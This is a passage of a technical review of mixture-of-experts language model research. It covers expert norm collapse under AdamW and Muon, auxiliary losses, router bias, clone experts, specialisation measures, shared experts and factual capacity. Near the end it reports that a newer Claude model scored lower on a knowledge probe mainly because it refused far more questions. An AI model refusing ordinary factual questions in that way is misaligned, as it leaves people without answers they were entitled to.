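Jin and colleagues found that the gradient scale AdamW records for lower-layer experts can fall far below $10^{-8}$. At $10^{-10}$, the gradient update is a hundredth of its normal size, but the decay term $\lambda w$ stays at full strength because it doesn't depend on the gradient.

A perfectly steady gradient of $10^{-10}$ could still hold its own. For a weight of 0.02, the decay term is 0.002 and the update 0.0099. But gradients on a weight that matters little tend to change sign from step to step, and then the pushes mostly cancel while the decay always points the same way. In the extreme case of random signs, the weight settles at a typical size of

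$$r\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1, weights settle at a size of 0.05 under normal updates ($r = 1$) and 0.0005 under updates a hundred times smaller. A weight that started at 0.02 would grow in the first case and shrink to a fortieth of its size in the second.

Weight decay shrinks weights slowly, so a short test run would probably miss the problem. Jin and colleagues used a cosine schedule, on which the learning rate averages about half its peak. On that schedule, a weight decay of 0.1 can cut a weight to a tenth of its original size over 90,000 steps only if the peak learning rate is at least about 0.0005.

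The shrinkage reinforces itself because an expert multiplies the effects of three matrices, so the gradient on each one depends on the size of the other two. If all three shrink to a tenth of their size, the gradient on each falls to roughly a hundredth of its previous value, which pushes it further below $\epsilon$.

The gradients are small partly because each expert sees only about 1 percent of the tokens (8 out of 768). But this is true in every layer, and the higher layers stay healthy. Jin and colleagues think the difference is how much the rest of the network comes to depend on a layer's experts. If the later layers learn to do without a lower layer's experts, those experts' outputs hardly affect the loss, and their gradients shrink.

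Training software can also affect whether a parameter decays on steps where it has no gradient. In *ExpertMuon-Compass*, AdamW skips the parameter on those steps, but software that records a gradient of zero instead would still apply weight decay. Jin and colleagues list the handling of gradient buffers in Megatron, Nvidia's training software, among the factors that can change how experts learn.

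### Restoring the norms didn't restore the experts

Reducing $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ stopped the norms from collapsing. Switching to Muon had nearly the same effect. Muon sets all the singular values of the update to each weight matrix to 1, so the size of the update hardly depends on the size of the gradient.

Muon also has an $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-7}$, but adds it to the norm of the entire momentum matrix. In the 60-billion-parameter model, an expert matrix has about 800,000 entries, so its norm is roughly 900 times the size of a typical entry. That alone makes Muon's $10^{-7}$ comparable to $10^{-10}$ in AdamW. Jin and colleagues put it nearer $10^{-11}$, perhaps because momentum adds up several recent gradients and is larger than any one of them. With their figure, a gradient of $10^{-10}$ would produce about 91 percent of a full update, compared with 1 percent in standard AdamW.

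Downstream task scores did not improve in line with the healthier norms. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* discusses these experiments and reports that masking the lower-layer experts still had little effect on the model trained with Muon.

The random-sign calculation shows how this can happen. With $r$ close to 1, a weight settles near 0.05 even if its gradients are pure noise. A small $\epsilon$ amplifies any gradient to full size without making it more informative. So although an expert whose weights have shrunk to a tenth can't contribute much, an expert with a normal weight norm may contribute just as little.

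Lowering $\epsilon$ has helped dense models. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found that lowering it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of a model with 4.8 billion parameters, and that raising it to $10^{-6}$ made the loss diverge. In those models, gradients tended to shrink as the network grew. AdamW's updates are not supposed to depend on the scale of the gradients, but *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) describes how $\epsilon$ makes them do so once the gradients are small enough. Restoring the updates helps a layer that the network needs, but the lower-layer experts had small gradients at least partly because the network had stopped needing them, and lowering $\epsilon$ doesn't change that.

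### A temporary loss on an early layer

Jin and colleagues conclude that the first few thousand training steps are critical. Those steps can determine which layers will have useful experts, and a layer that the other layers have learned to ignore has trouble recovering.

Their remedy is LM (language model) Loss as Auxiliary Loss, or LLAL. It sends the hidden state after the first MoE layer straight to the model's output head (the final matrix, which turns hidden states into next-token probabilities) and adds the prediction error to the ordinary loss. The later layers play no part in this prediction, so they can't reduce its error in place of the first layer. Once the later layers use the early experts' output, the ordinary loss gives those experts a gradient and the extra loss can be removed.

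Jin and colleagues applied LLAL to the 180-billion-parameter model for only 4,000 of its 135,000 training steps. This prevented the collapse and improved validation loss and load balance. The model's score rose by 2.8 points on MMLU and by 4.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test.

This is the best evidence that the collapse had hurt the model. Part of the gain may still have nothing to do with the routed experts, since the extra loss also trains the attention weights and the shared expert in the lowest layers. A run with the same auxiliary loss and a dense layer in place of the first MoE layer would separate the two effects. If that model gained nearly as much, the 768 routed experts would not be the reason for the gain.

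### Have others seen it?

Ten people wrote the post, and its byline lists no employers. Five of them also wrote the earlier post on models with 512 experts per layer. In that earlier post, Li and colleagues also found that the router z-loss, a penalty on large router scores, can wreck the last layer when it is too strong while helping the first layers.

No other group appears to have repeated the experiments with $\epsilon$ or LLAL. The Muon paper comes closest to an outside assessment, but it mostly studies load balance, in models with 55 million and 108 million active parameters. It notes that Jin and colleagues' comparison of optimisers and load balance had one run per setting.

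The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two MoE language models, describes an independent case that resembles norm collapse. In preliminary runs with Muon, experts started to collapse after about 450 billion tokens, and the collapse spread layer by layer through the first three MoE layers until training diverged. The Laguna team attributed this to a mismatch in weight decay. The decay per step is $\eta\lambda$, and Muon's learning rate was roughly ten times AdamW's, so the same $\lambda$ shrank the weights about ten times as much per step. The team fixed the problem by rescaling Muon's learning rate.

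This supports the weight-decay part of the explanation and shows that Muon alone does not prevent the failure. But the failure was easy to notice, and "expert collapse" in the report could mean either shrinking weights or uneven load. The same ambiguity affects Trinity Large, another model trained with Muon. According to the Muon paper, its experts collapsed in early runs, and the team then made six changes at once, so nobody knows which one helped.

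Masking studies of finished models disagree about where the dispensable experts are. *EAT* (2026) found that layers 0 to 23 needed only 1.3 to 1.5 active experts per token, while layers 24 to 30 needed nearly all of theirs. That fits the pattern in the 60-billion-parameter model. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) found the reverse, that late layers tolerated the loss of low-magnitude experts but earlier layers did not. In those late layers, the router had almost no preference among the experts, which may have made them interchangeable. Experts in the lower layers evidently contribute little in some MoE models but not in all.

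### Collapsed layers in released models

Jin and colleagues also audited models with public weights and found collapsed layers in Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5-pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. So the pattern isn't confined to an architecture that its designers chose because it fails easily. The finished weights alone can't show the cause, which could be the optimiser settings, the data or the way the developers built the model.

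They also found that in some layers of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's successor to Kimi K2, the balancing bias overrode the router's first choice for more than 70 percent of tokens. Occasionally it promoted experts that the router had ranked below 400th. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104.2 billion are active on each token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

The Muon paper reports from the same audit that the bias also shut out the top-scoring expert for most tokens in some layers of Kimi K2 and GLM-5, including the first MoE layer, but for almost no tokens in DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both Kimi models and GLM-5 were trained with Muon, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was too, so the optimiser alone can't explain the difference.

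An override sounds like a waste of whatever the router learned, and it may be harmless. Let $c$ be the average of all the hidden states $h$ that reach a router. The part of expert $i$'s score that comes before any rescaling splits into

$$h \cdot e_i = c \cdot e_i + (h - c) \cdot e_i.$$

The term $c \cdot e_i$ is the same for every token, so only the other term depends on the particular token. If $c \cdot e_i$ is large for one expert, that expert becomes the first choice for nearly every token, and the bias has to lower its score for nearly all of them. In the Muon paper's small models, the hidden states entering the first router had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 with Muon and 0.07 with AdamW, so the shared term did affect routing.

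In the paper, subtracting the average from that router's input removed the early overload over the first 3,000 steps and changed the loss by less than 0.003. It is unclear whether the same holds for Kimi K3, since a shared preference would have to be very strong to promote an expert from below 400th place.

### Clones that the router can't tell apart

Two large blocks of layers in Qwen3.8-Max resemble each other, which Jin and colleagues take as a possible sign that Alibaba extended the model by copying layers. Developers do extend models this way, because a copy starts with everything the original learned. When they copy experts, the copies risk no longer receiving tokens, which is a different problem from norm collapse.

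Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, describes a model with 120 billion parameters that he grew in stages on a single machine with eight GPUs. The last stage turned a layer's 20 routed experts into 460 by making 23 variants of each, and 12 of the 460 run on each token. The router's 20 expert embeddings also became 460, as copies with a little random noise.

Copying looked safer than starting with experts that differ. When Shravan first converted a dense model into an MoE model, he had tried mathematical rotations to make the new experts as distinct as possible. The rotations made the experts different but destroyed what they had learned from the dense model. The loss started near 12, about what random weights give, compared with 5.0 to 5.8 for experts made from overlapping pieces of the dense layer and 2.9 for the dense model itself.

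The trouble with clones is in the router. If experts $a$ and $b$ come from the same original, and $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ are the noise added to their embeddings, their scores for a token differ by only

$$s_a - s_b = h \cdot (\delta_a - \delta_b).$$

Noise determines which sibling runs and learns, and the others stay unchanged. Shravan calls this clone-family collapse. Over the first few hundred steps, the number of dead experts rose from 27 to 38, 122, 154 and then 168 of 460. The ten busiest experts took about 10 percent of the routing, compared with 2.2 percent under an even load.

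He then replaced the fixed top-12 rule with probabilistic selection early in training, so that an expert with a slightly lower score still had some chance of running. From the same starting weights, no expert died, and the share of the ten busiest experts fell to a few percent.

The evidence for the two parts of this account differs in quality. The counts from 27 to 168 come from records of training sessions, not saved logs, and from plain clones that weren't used in the released model. For the released model, Shravan gave half of each clone's neurons new random weights. If he chose those neurons independently for each clone, two clones of the same expert had only about a quarter of their neurons in common.

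The released model kept top-k routing in some parts of the run, and the saved logs from those parts show the same early concentration, with the share of the ten busiest experts rising from around 5 percent. Making the experts less alike wasn't enough to prevent this, presumably because the router compares embeddings and doesn't use the experts' weights. Keeping all 460 experts alive allowed the clones to become different, but a dead-expert count of zero doesn't show that any of them did.

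## What experts specialise in, and designs that use smaller and shared experts

An expert is specialised if it handles some kind of token, topic or operation more than the other experts in its layer do. All the experts in a layer can receive tokens and compute different functions without any of them being specialised. If a router gave 64 experts the same random mixture of text, they would probably learn different functions, because they start from different random weights, but none would specialise in law or Python. Conversely, a router could send legal text to one expert and code to another, and the two could still compute much the same function.

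### Scoring an expert against its layer

Common words make up much of any text, so an expert that mostly processes "the" and "of" may have no speciality. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, therefore compare each expert with a base rate, the average over all experts in its layer. They sort the model's vocabulary into groups of similar tokens, at several levels of detail from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones. $P_i(c)$ is the share of expert $i$'s tokens that fall into group $c$, and $Q(c)$ is the average of that share across the layer's experts. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

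$$S_i = \frac12\sum_c P_i(c)\log_2\frac{P_i(c)}{M(c)} + \frac12\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \frac{P_i+Q}{2}.$$

The score is 0 if the expert's mix of tokens matches the average and 1 if the two have no group in common. If there are only two groups, code and everything else, and half of all tokens are code, an expert whose tokens are 90 percent code scores 0.15, and one that receives only code scores 0.31.

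An expert that receives few tokens can look specialised by chance. If it drew 10,000 tokens at random from 5,000 equally common groups, its expected specialisation score would be about 0.12. With 100,000 tokens it would be about 0.01. Herbst and colleagues simulate such a random expert for each real one and subtract the random expert's expected score from the real expert's score.

The score has two versions. The routing score uses the tokens that the router sends to the expert. The output score uses the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely, found by multiplying that output directly by the model's final matrix. This shortcut is unreliable in early layers, whose outputs are still far from a prediction.

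### Narrow jobs

Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence label for every expert in 14 layers of three models: OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Each label was based on 20 passages in which the expert's gated output was especially large. The labels describe four kinds of job: completing word fragments, such as chemical suffixes; handling grammar, such as what follows "and"; covering a subject, such as patents; and enforcing formatting. A few experts are very narrow, including one in Qwen3 for the provinces and districts of Iran.

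The scores of three OLMoE experts show how far routing and output can diverge:

| Layer and job | Routing score, 10 groups | Routing score, 5,000 groups | Output score, 10 groups | Output score, 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |
| 14: rules of role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| 15: closing brackets in LaTeX formulas | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |

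The bracket expert receives many kinds of tokens but promotes only a few. The name expert is the opposite, and its routing scores are among the highest in the model. Its score with 10 groups is still below the 0.15 of the hypothetical expert with 90 percent code, so by this measure OLMoE's router separates broad kinds of tokens only weakly.

In OLMoE's late layers, output scores were much higher with 5,000 groups than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because merging two groups can never raise the divergence, so fine groups will nearly always give higher scores than coarse ones, whatever the experts do. The random expert doesn't correct for this, since it has no preferences. An expert that always promoted the same few arbitrary tokens would also get a high output score,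 so evidence that the preferences mean something has to come from the labels.

To test the labels, a second language model picked which of 20 passages fitted each one. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of picks that were correct with the share of matching passages that were picked. Picking every passage would score 0.67, because half of them matched. The matching passages came from those for which the expert's output was largest, so a label that scores well may describe only a small part of what the expert processes.

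*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applied the same labelling method with a stricter judge. For each expert, 15 of the 100 passages were right, so picking every passage would score 0.26. The labels averaged 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, listing the 100 tokens that most often accompany an expert scored higher, at 0.34. The two tests differ too much to compare their scores directly, but the first test's high scores are clearly due in part to its easy conditions.

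Herbst and colleagues also wrote new prompts from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts and measured which experts raised the score of the expected word. The labelled expert was among the top eight contributors in most cases, which is good evidence that the labels capture a real effect. Their control is less informative. On prompts meant for other experts, the router skipped the labelled expert in 80 percent of cases, but it would skip a randomly chosen expert 87.5 percent of the time because OLMoE runs only eight of 64 experts.

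### Tokens, contexts and subjects

Researchers disagree about whether routing depends on the token, its context or the subject of the text. Jiang and colleagues saw no obvious link between topic and expert in Mixtral, whose experts probably began as copies of one another. Lasy and colleagues repeated that analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, including computer code, scientific papers and legal text. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from each part by that part's share of all tokens. A specialist would have a ratio far above 1 for its own part and near zero for the rest. Most ratios were close to 1, although a few experts had much higher ratios for code or scientific papers.

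Lasy and colleagues propose that an expert specialises in several unrelated things at once. They tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a small number of active features, many of which correspond to a concept that people can name. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with one subject should have all 20 in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 10.8 in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, both closer to the random figure than to one. One cluster is a strict standard, though, since a subject as broad as medicine could reasonably fill several. One of the experts ran on both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

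They give two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. Two unrelated topics seldom occur together, so an expert can store both in the same weights with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute. If a training batch contained only medical text, an even load would require every expert to process some of it, so medicine could not be left to a single expert. This second reason applies mainly to small batches, so it probably matters less for OLMoE, whose batches hold about four million tokens, and for Qwen3, which computes its balancing loss over the whole batch.

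Token identity explains part of the routing in some models. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict, from about a million tokens, which experts the router would choose:

| Information used for the prediction | OLMoE, layer 11 (F1) | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The last row should be high, because the router is a linear function of the hidden state. The gap between that row and the rows above it is more informative. It is small in OLMoE and wide in gpt-oss-20b, so context must matter far more in gpt-oss-20b.

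*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* reports the same dependence on context. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" was sent to mostly the same experts in everyday text and in code at the first layer, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. This contradicts a 2024 claim, based on OpenMoE, that routing ignores context. The paper attributes that earlier result to too little training. It argues that tokens with similar hidden states go to similar experts, and that this similarity need not match the way people divide text into subjects.

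One of its tests used solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition problems in mathematics. It ran them through three MoE models and compared the sets of experts that handled 80 percent of each solution's tokens. Solutions to the same problem by two different writers shared about 60 percent of those experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same writer. The test shows that routing doesn't identify the problem, but it gives little evidence about broad subjects because every text was about mathematics. When the paper compared mathematical pages with general web text, pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states, and their experts differed accordingly.

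*Same-Expert Iteration Improves a Translation MoE Where Expert Communication Does Not* (2026) studies a small translation model with four layers and 32 experts per layer. Pairs of experts received very different tokens, with an average divergence of 0.89 in the first layer and 0.52 in the last. But training on both English–German and English–French text didn't make experts specialise by language pair.

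Other evidence suggests that some experts specialise by subject. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, conclude that domain-specific experts exist in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They also report that steering a model by domain, with no further training, worked better than fine-tuning it. Lasy and colleagues reply to similar findings, including the success of pruning for a single task, that an expert can be important for code without specialising in it. Both can be true. Ordinary training does not require experts to match human categories, though developers can add losses that push them toward chosen domains.

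### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

If an expert does several jobs, its individual neurons may be the better unit to study. Herbst and colleagues tested how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a verb or a line of code that imports a library. Neurons in MoE models did better than those in dense models with a similar number of active parameters, and the advantage grew as routing became sparser. However, MoE models had more chances to score well, because the study reported the best layer of each dense model but the best expert from any layer of each MoE model, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts.

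*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* measures neurons across whole layers. It scores a neuron's importance for a set of texts by the total size of what it adds to the layer's output:

$$I = \lVert w_{down} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g(t)\,a(t)\big)^2}.$$

Here $a(t)$ is the neuron's value on token $t$, $g(t)$ is its expert's gate (zero when the expert doesn't run), and $w_{down}$ is the neuron's column in the output matrix. The researchers calculated this quantity in six models for nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They selected the top 1 percent of neurons in each layer for each group.

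Those neurons were concentrated in a few experts. Depending on the model, the top 10 percent of experts held 53 to 84 percent of a group's selected neurons, compared with about 10 percent if the neurons were spread evenly. The selection also depended on the text. Two samples from the same group shared 51 to 68 percent of their selected neurons, while samples from different groups shared 8 to 13 percent. The overlap between different domains is more than the 1 percent expected by chance, but most of each set is distinct.

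The formula favours concentration, because a neuron scores zero whenever its expert doesn't run. Two samples of medical text could therefore share selected neurons simply because the router sends both to the same experts. As a control, the researchers drew neurons at random while keeping the number selected in each expert fixed. With the top 6.25 percent of neurons selected, the real overlap was 22 to 40 points higher than in the control, so the samples shared important neurons within experts as well as the experts themselves.

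They next looked at neurons selected for only one group of text, and called an expert enriched if it held significantly more of one group's neurons than expected. Enriched experts made up 13 to 23 percent of all experts and held 66 to 83 percent of these exclusive neurons. The router sent them more tokens from the matching group than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points of all routing choices. Most enriched experts also contained neurons for other groups, which explains how an expert can prefer a domain without being devoted to it. This also suggests that counting specialised experts gives a poor estimate of how much of a model's capacity is specialised.

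The neurons inside an expert keep changing in relative importance after the expert's own role has settled. In OLMoE, the median correlation between neighbouring training checkpoints was 0.99 for the importance ranking of experts and 0.94 for that of neurons. The small changes added up over pretraining, and the neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34. Measuring expert usage would miss most of this change.

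### DeepSeekMoE's answer to redundancy

Dai and colleagues designed DeepSeekMoE in 2024 to make experts more specialised. Its shared experts are meant to keep common knowledge out of the routed ones. Its experts are small so that the model can have more of them, because with only eight or 16, each has to learn very different kinds of knowledge.

Splitting 16 experts into 64 lets the router choose from 4.4 billion sets of experts. If one of the 64 is shared, 63 routed experts remain, of which seven run, and the number of possible sets falls to about 553 million. That is still 4.6 million times the 120 sets possible in the unsplit layer. These counts measure how finely the router could combine knowledge, but not how many of the combinations training will make useful.

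Dai and colleagues compared this layout with GShard, an earlier Google design that runs two of 16 full-sized experts. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens:

| Model | Total expert parameters | Active expert parameters | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 1.89B | 0.24B | 1.867 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 2.83B | 0.35B | 1.808 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1.89B | 0.24B | 1.808 |
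| Dense model, all 16 experts always on | 1.89B | 1.89B | 1.806 |

DeepSeekMoE matched a GShard model that had 50 percent more expert parameters, and almost matched the dense model that Dai and colleagues treat as the upper limit. That dense model has feed-forward layers 16 times the normal size but no extra attention, so a better-proportioned dense model with as many parameters might have set a higher limit. When Dai and colleagues changed one thing at a time, adding a shared expert to GShard improved results on most benchmarks, and so did each further split into smaller experts.

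The DeepSeekMoE paper also tests for redundancy by masking experts. For each token, it switches off the fraction of experts that the router scores highest and lets the next-best ones run instead. The loss rose faster in DeepSeekMoE than in the larger GShard model, which the paper takes as a sign that DeepSeekMoE's experts are harder to replace. The comparison is biased toward this result because the GShard model had 50 percent more expert parameters to fall back on. The test also misses any copy of an expert that the router doesn't rank just below the original.

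Average loss can hide which tokens are harmed. The later masking experiment by Engmann and colleagues switched off seven of each token's eight experts in OLMoE without replacing them. In the last layer, the loss rose by less than 0.02 for the median token but by at least 2.63 for the worst 5 percent. An increase of 2.63 cuts the probability of the correct token about fourteenfold. Particular experts may be irreplaceable for a small minority of tokens and nearly irrelevant for the rest.

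In another test, Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert and ran one more routed expert in its place. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, worse than the 2.060 of their dense model with a tenth of the parameters. They conclude that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts lack. But removing any component that had run on every training token would probably do harm, and the test doesn't show that routed experts would have failed to learn the same knowledge in a model trained without a shared expert.

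### What later models kept

Most later models kept the small experts. The expert width is 3.5 times the hidden size in Mixtral but a quarter of it in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Use of shared experts has varied more. Alibaba dropped and then restored them, and among the models that Herbst and colleagues list, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B has two, Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash has one, and gpt-oss-20b has none.

Shared experts have no gates, so their outputs are added together, and two of them compute exactly what one expert of twice the width would. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that changing their number at a fixed total width should make only numerical and engineering differences. Dai and colleagues varied the width by comparing one, two and four shared experts among eight active ones, which gave the shared experts an eighth, a quarter and half of each token's expert computation.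 The losses were 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811, so the proportion hardly mattered at that scale.

A shared expert did help in a smaller experiment. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) trained small MoE layers to imitate one dense layer of Pythia-70m, a tiny language model. When all 256 neurons belonged to routed experts, the imitation layer left 3.0 percent of the variation in the dense layer's output unexplained. Giving half of the neurons to a shared expert lowered this to 2.3 percent.

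*Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest case against shared experts. Li, Ma and colleagues trained matched models with two shared experts and with none, at four sizes from 100 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The shared experts helped when six experts ran on each token, but the advantage shrank or vanished as the number rose to eight and ten. Going from six active experts to ten lowered perplexity by 0.87 to 2.23 in the models without shared experts, but by at most 0.58 in those with them, and perplexity rose slightly in two of the four models with shared experts.

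Li and colleagues attribute this to shared experts dominating the layer's output. In a model with 498 million parameters, switching off a shared expert did far more damage than switching off a routed one. They also replaced the learned router with random choices, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this hurt the model with shared experts much less than the model without them, so its routed experts mattered less. The damage from random routing should grow as experts specialise. It grew steadily over training in the models without shared experts, but barely changed between 20 and 50 percent of training in the models with them.

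Part of this dominance may come from the gates. The shared experts ran at full weight, while the six active routed experts had gates from a softmax over all 64. Li and colleagues didn't rescale these gates, so they added up to less than 1. DeepSeek-V3 rescales its gates, so the imbalance could be smaller there. But in the layers with norm collapse, it was also only the routed experts that shrank, even though that model used a sigmoid router. A shared expert can remove common knowledge from the routed experts, as Dai and colleagues intended, but it can also leave them contributing too little.

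## How much capacity redundancy costs

Overlapping experts waste capacity only if their parameters would otherwise have been useful. How much they waste depends on what capacity means, and researchers use the word for three quantities.

| Capacity as | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge stored | Bits of factual information that a model can reproduce, per stored parameter |
| Quality for a given size | Loss, compared with that of a dense model with the same total parameters |
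| Compute saved | Arithmetic that a dense model needs to reach the same loss, divided by the arithmetic that the MoE model needs |

Redundancy would reduce the knowledge a layer can store, the quality of its predictions, and the compute it saves, but not equally. Take a layer that runs one of its 32 experts on each token. If all 32 were copies, the layer would store no more than one expert could, predict text no better than an ordinary feed-forward layer the size of one expert, and save no compute. If the experts formed 16 identical pairs, the layer could store only half as much knowledge. Prediction quality and compute savings would drop by less, because loss falls more and more slowly as a model grows. If the training text contained fewer facts than the model had room for, the duplicates might do no harm.

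### Counting stored facts

The most direct measurement comes from invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated people with a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. A model can't work out any of these from the others, so it has to store them. There are

$$S_0 = 2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263$$

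possible combinations of the attributes other than the name, so one person's set takes $\log_2 S_0 = 47.6$ bits.

A fact counts only to the extent that the model can predict it. If $p$ is the model's summed loss on one person's attributes, those attributes count for $\log_2(S_0/e^p)$ bits. If the model predicts every attribute perfectly, $p = 0$ and the count is the full 47.6 bits. If it predicts everything perfectly except the employer, and gives equal probability to each of the 263 possible employers, $p = \ln 263$ and the count is 39.6 bits. The capacity ratio is the total of these counts over all the people, plus a similar count for their names, divided by the number of parameters. Its unit is bits per parameter.

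Dense models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. The models' depth and width had little effect on these figures.

Allen-Zhu and Li then replaced each feed-forward layer with 32 experts and ran one per token. With a hidden size of $d$, the experts in a layer have $64d^2$ parameters in total and the attention has $4d^2$. Each token uses one expert, which has $2d^2$ parameters, and all of the attention, so the model stores $68/6 \approx 11.3$ times as many parameters as it uses for each token.

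| | 1,000 presentations | 100 presentations |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in knowledge per total parameter, against dense | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Capacity utilisation | 77% | 67% |
| Utilisation if only active parameters counted | 9% | 9% |
| Knowledge compared with a dense model of equal active size | 8.7 times | 7.6 times |

Attention can't explain the result because it has only 6 percent of the MoE model's parameters. It does store facts, since dense models without feed-forward layers still reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations. But even if the MoE model's attention were full, the experts would have to be at about 75 and 65 percent of dense capacity to account for the totals.

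Redundancy can therefore explain at most the missing 23 or 33 percent in this experiment, relative to a dense model. Some of that shortfall probably has other causes. Each expert sees only a fraction of the training tokens and so learns more slowly, which fits the larger shortfall after 100 presentations. The training software also capped each expert's load at twice an equal share. Allen-Zhu and Li don't compare the experts with one another, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

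The utilisation figures also take the dense model as 100 percent, but a dense model doesn't use all of its parameters' theoretical capacity. Reducing the parameters to 8 bits each didn't lower the model's capacity, so 2 bits per parameter is at most a quarter of what they could hold.

These small models learned from clean, artificial data, and ordinary training text is much messier. When seven eighths of the tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared less than once, dense models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 presentations of each useful fact. That test didn't include MoE models, so it is unknown whether experts would keep 67 percent of dense capacity under the same conditions.

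A model can also survive expert pruning because it had unused capacity. The dense models learned nearly all of the data when it needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, and models with more parameters than they needed for this had capacity left over. Near the limit, removing the last of $L$ layers could destroy much more than $1/L$ of the knowledge.

### Recall of real facts

For released models, nobody knows exactly which facts the training text contained, so researchers have to rely on question sets. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026; not the Li who co-authored the biography study) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. Many of the questions ask when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. A model can't reason its way to such answers, so the score should reflect what it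 has stored.

Li fitted a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of model size. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that size accounts for.

| Models | Measure of size | $R^2$ | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 dense | All parameters | 0.88 | 15.1 |
| 41 MoE | Total parameters | 0.67 | 14.5 |
| 41 MoE | Active parameters | 0.41 | 14.4 |
| All 93 | Total parameters | 0.91 | 15.9 |

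Total parameters predict factual recall better than active parameters, as expected if experts that don't run on a given token still store facts for other tokens. The fits also suggest that an MoE model recalls about as many facts as a dense model of the same total size, although Li doesn't compare pairs of equal size. The slope for all 93 models is better evidence of this than the similar slopes for the two groups, since parallel lines can lie far apart. The overall slope is steeper than either group's. If the MoE models are larger on average, which is plausible because the biggest open models are MoEs, this can happen only if they score slightly higher than the dense line predicts, whereas widespread waste should have made them score lower.

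The fit is too loose to be of much use for judging any single model. If half of a model's parameters were useless, its score should fall by about $14.5 \times \log_{10} 2 = 4.4$ points, but Li's 90 percent prediction interval covers sizes about 3.2 times smaller or larger than the estimate, or roughly 8 points either way.

Refusals also distort the scores, because declining to answer counts the same as not knowing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6 percent. Li attributes most of this gap to the newer model's much higher refusal rate. Li also left out open models that refused excessively or that later training had damaged.

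The result is a correlation across models from many companies. Larger models may also have trained on more or better text, which the fit doesn't account for. Li, the only author, directed a coding agent that did most of the work. An outside check of an earlier version found that the scoring code didn't match its description, and the current version uses a simpler scoring rule.

### Memorising and reasoning

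Models use their parameters for more than storing facts. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared MoE and dense models on tasks that need memory and on tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

The memory test had models learn phone books of up to 3 million entries, each pairing an invented name with an eight-digit number. A model's score was the largest book it could reproduce with at least 90 percent accuracy. Scores depended on total parameters, and MoE models matched dense models of the same total size even when they ran only two of 64 experts. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many active parameters.

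This result agrees with the one from the biographies, but the phone books tested how much a model could learn quickly more than how much it could store. Three million eight-digit numbers contain about 80 million bits, which a dense model with 40 million parameters could store at 2 bits per parameter. The larger models were far from full, and training presented each entry at most 15 times.

The reasoning task was to find the shortest route between two points in a 50-point network. Adding experts improved accuracy only a little. Accuracy instead rose with the number of active parameters.

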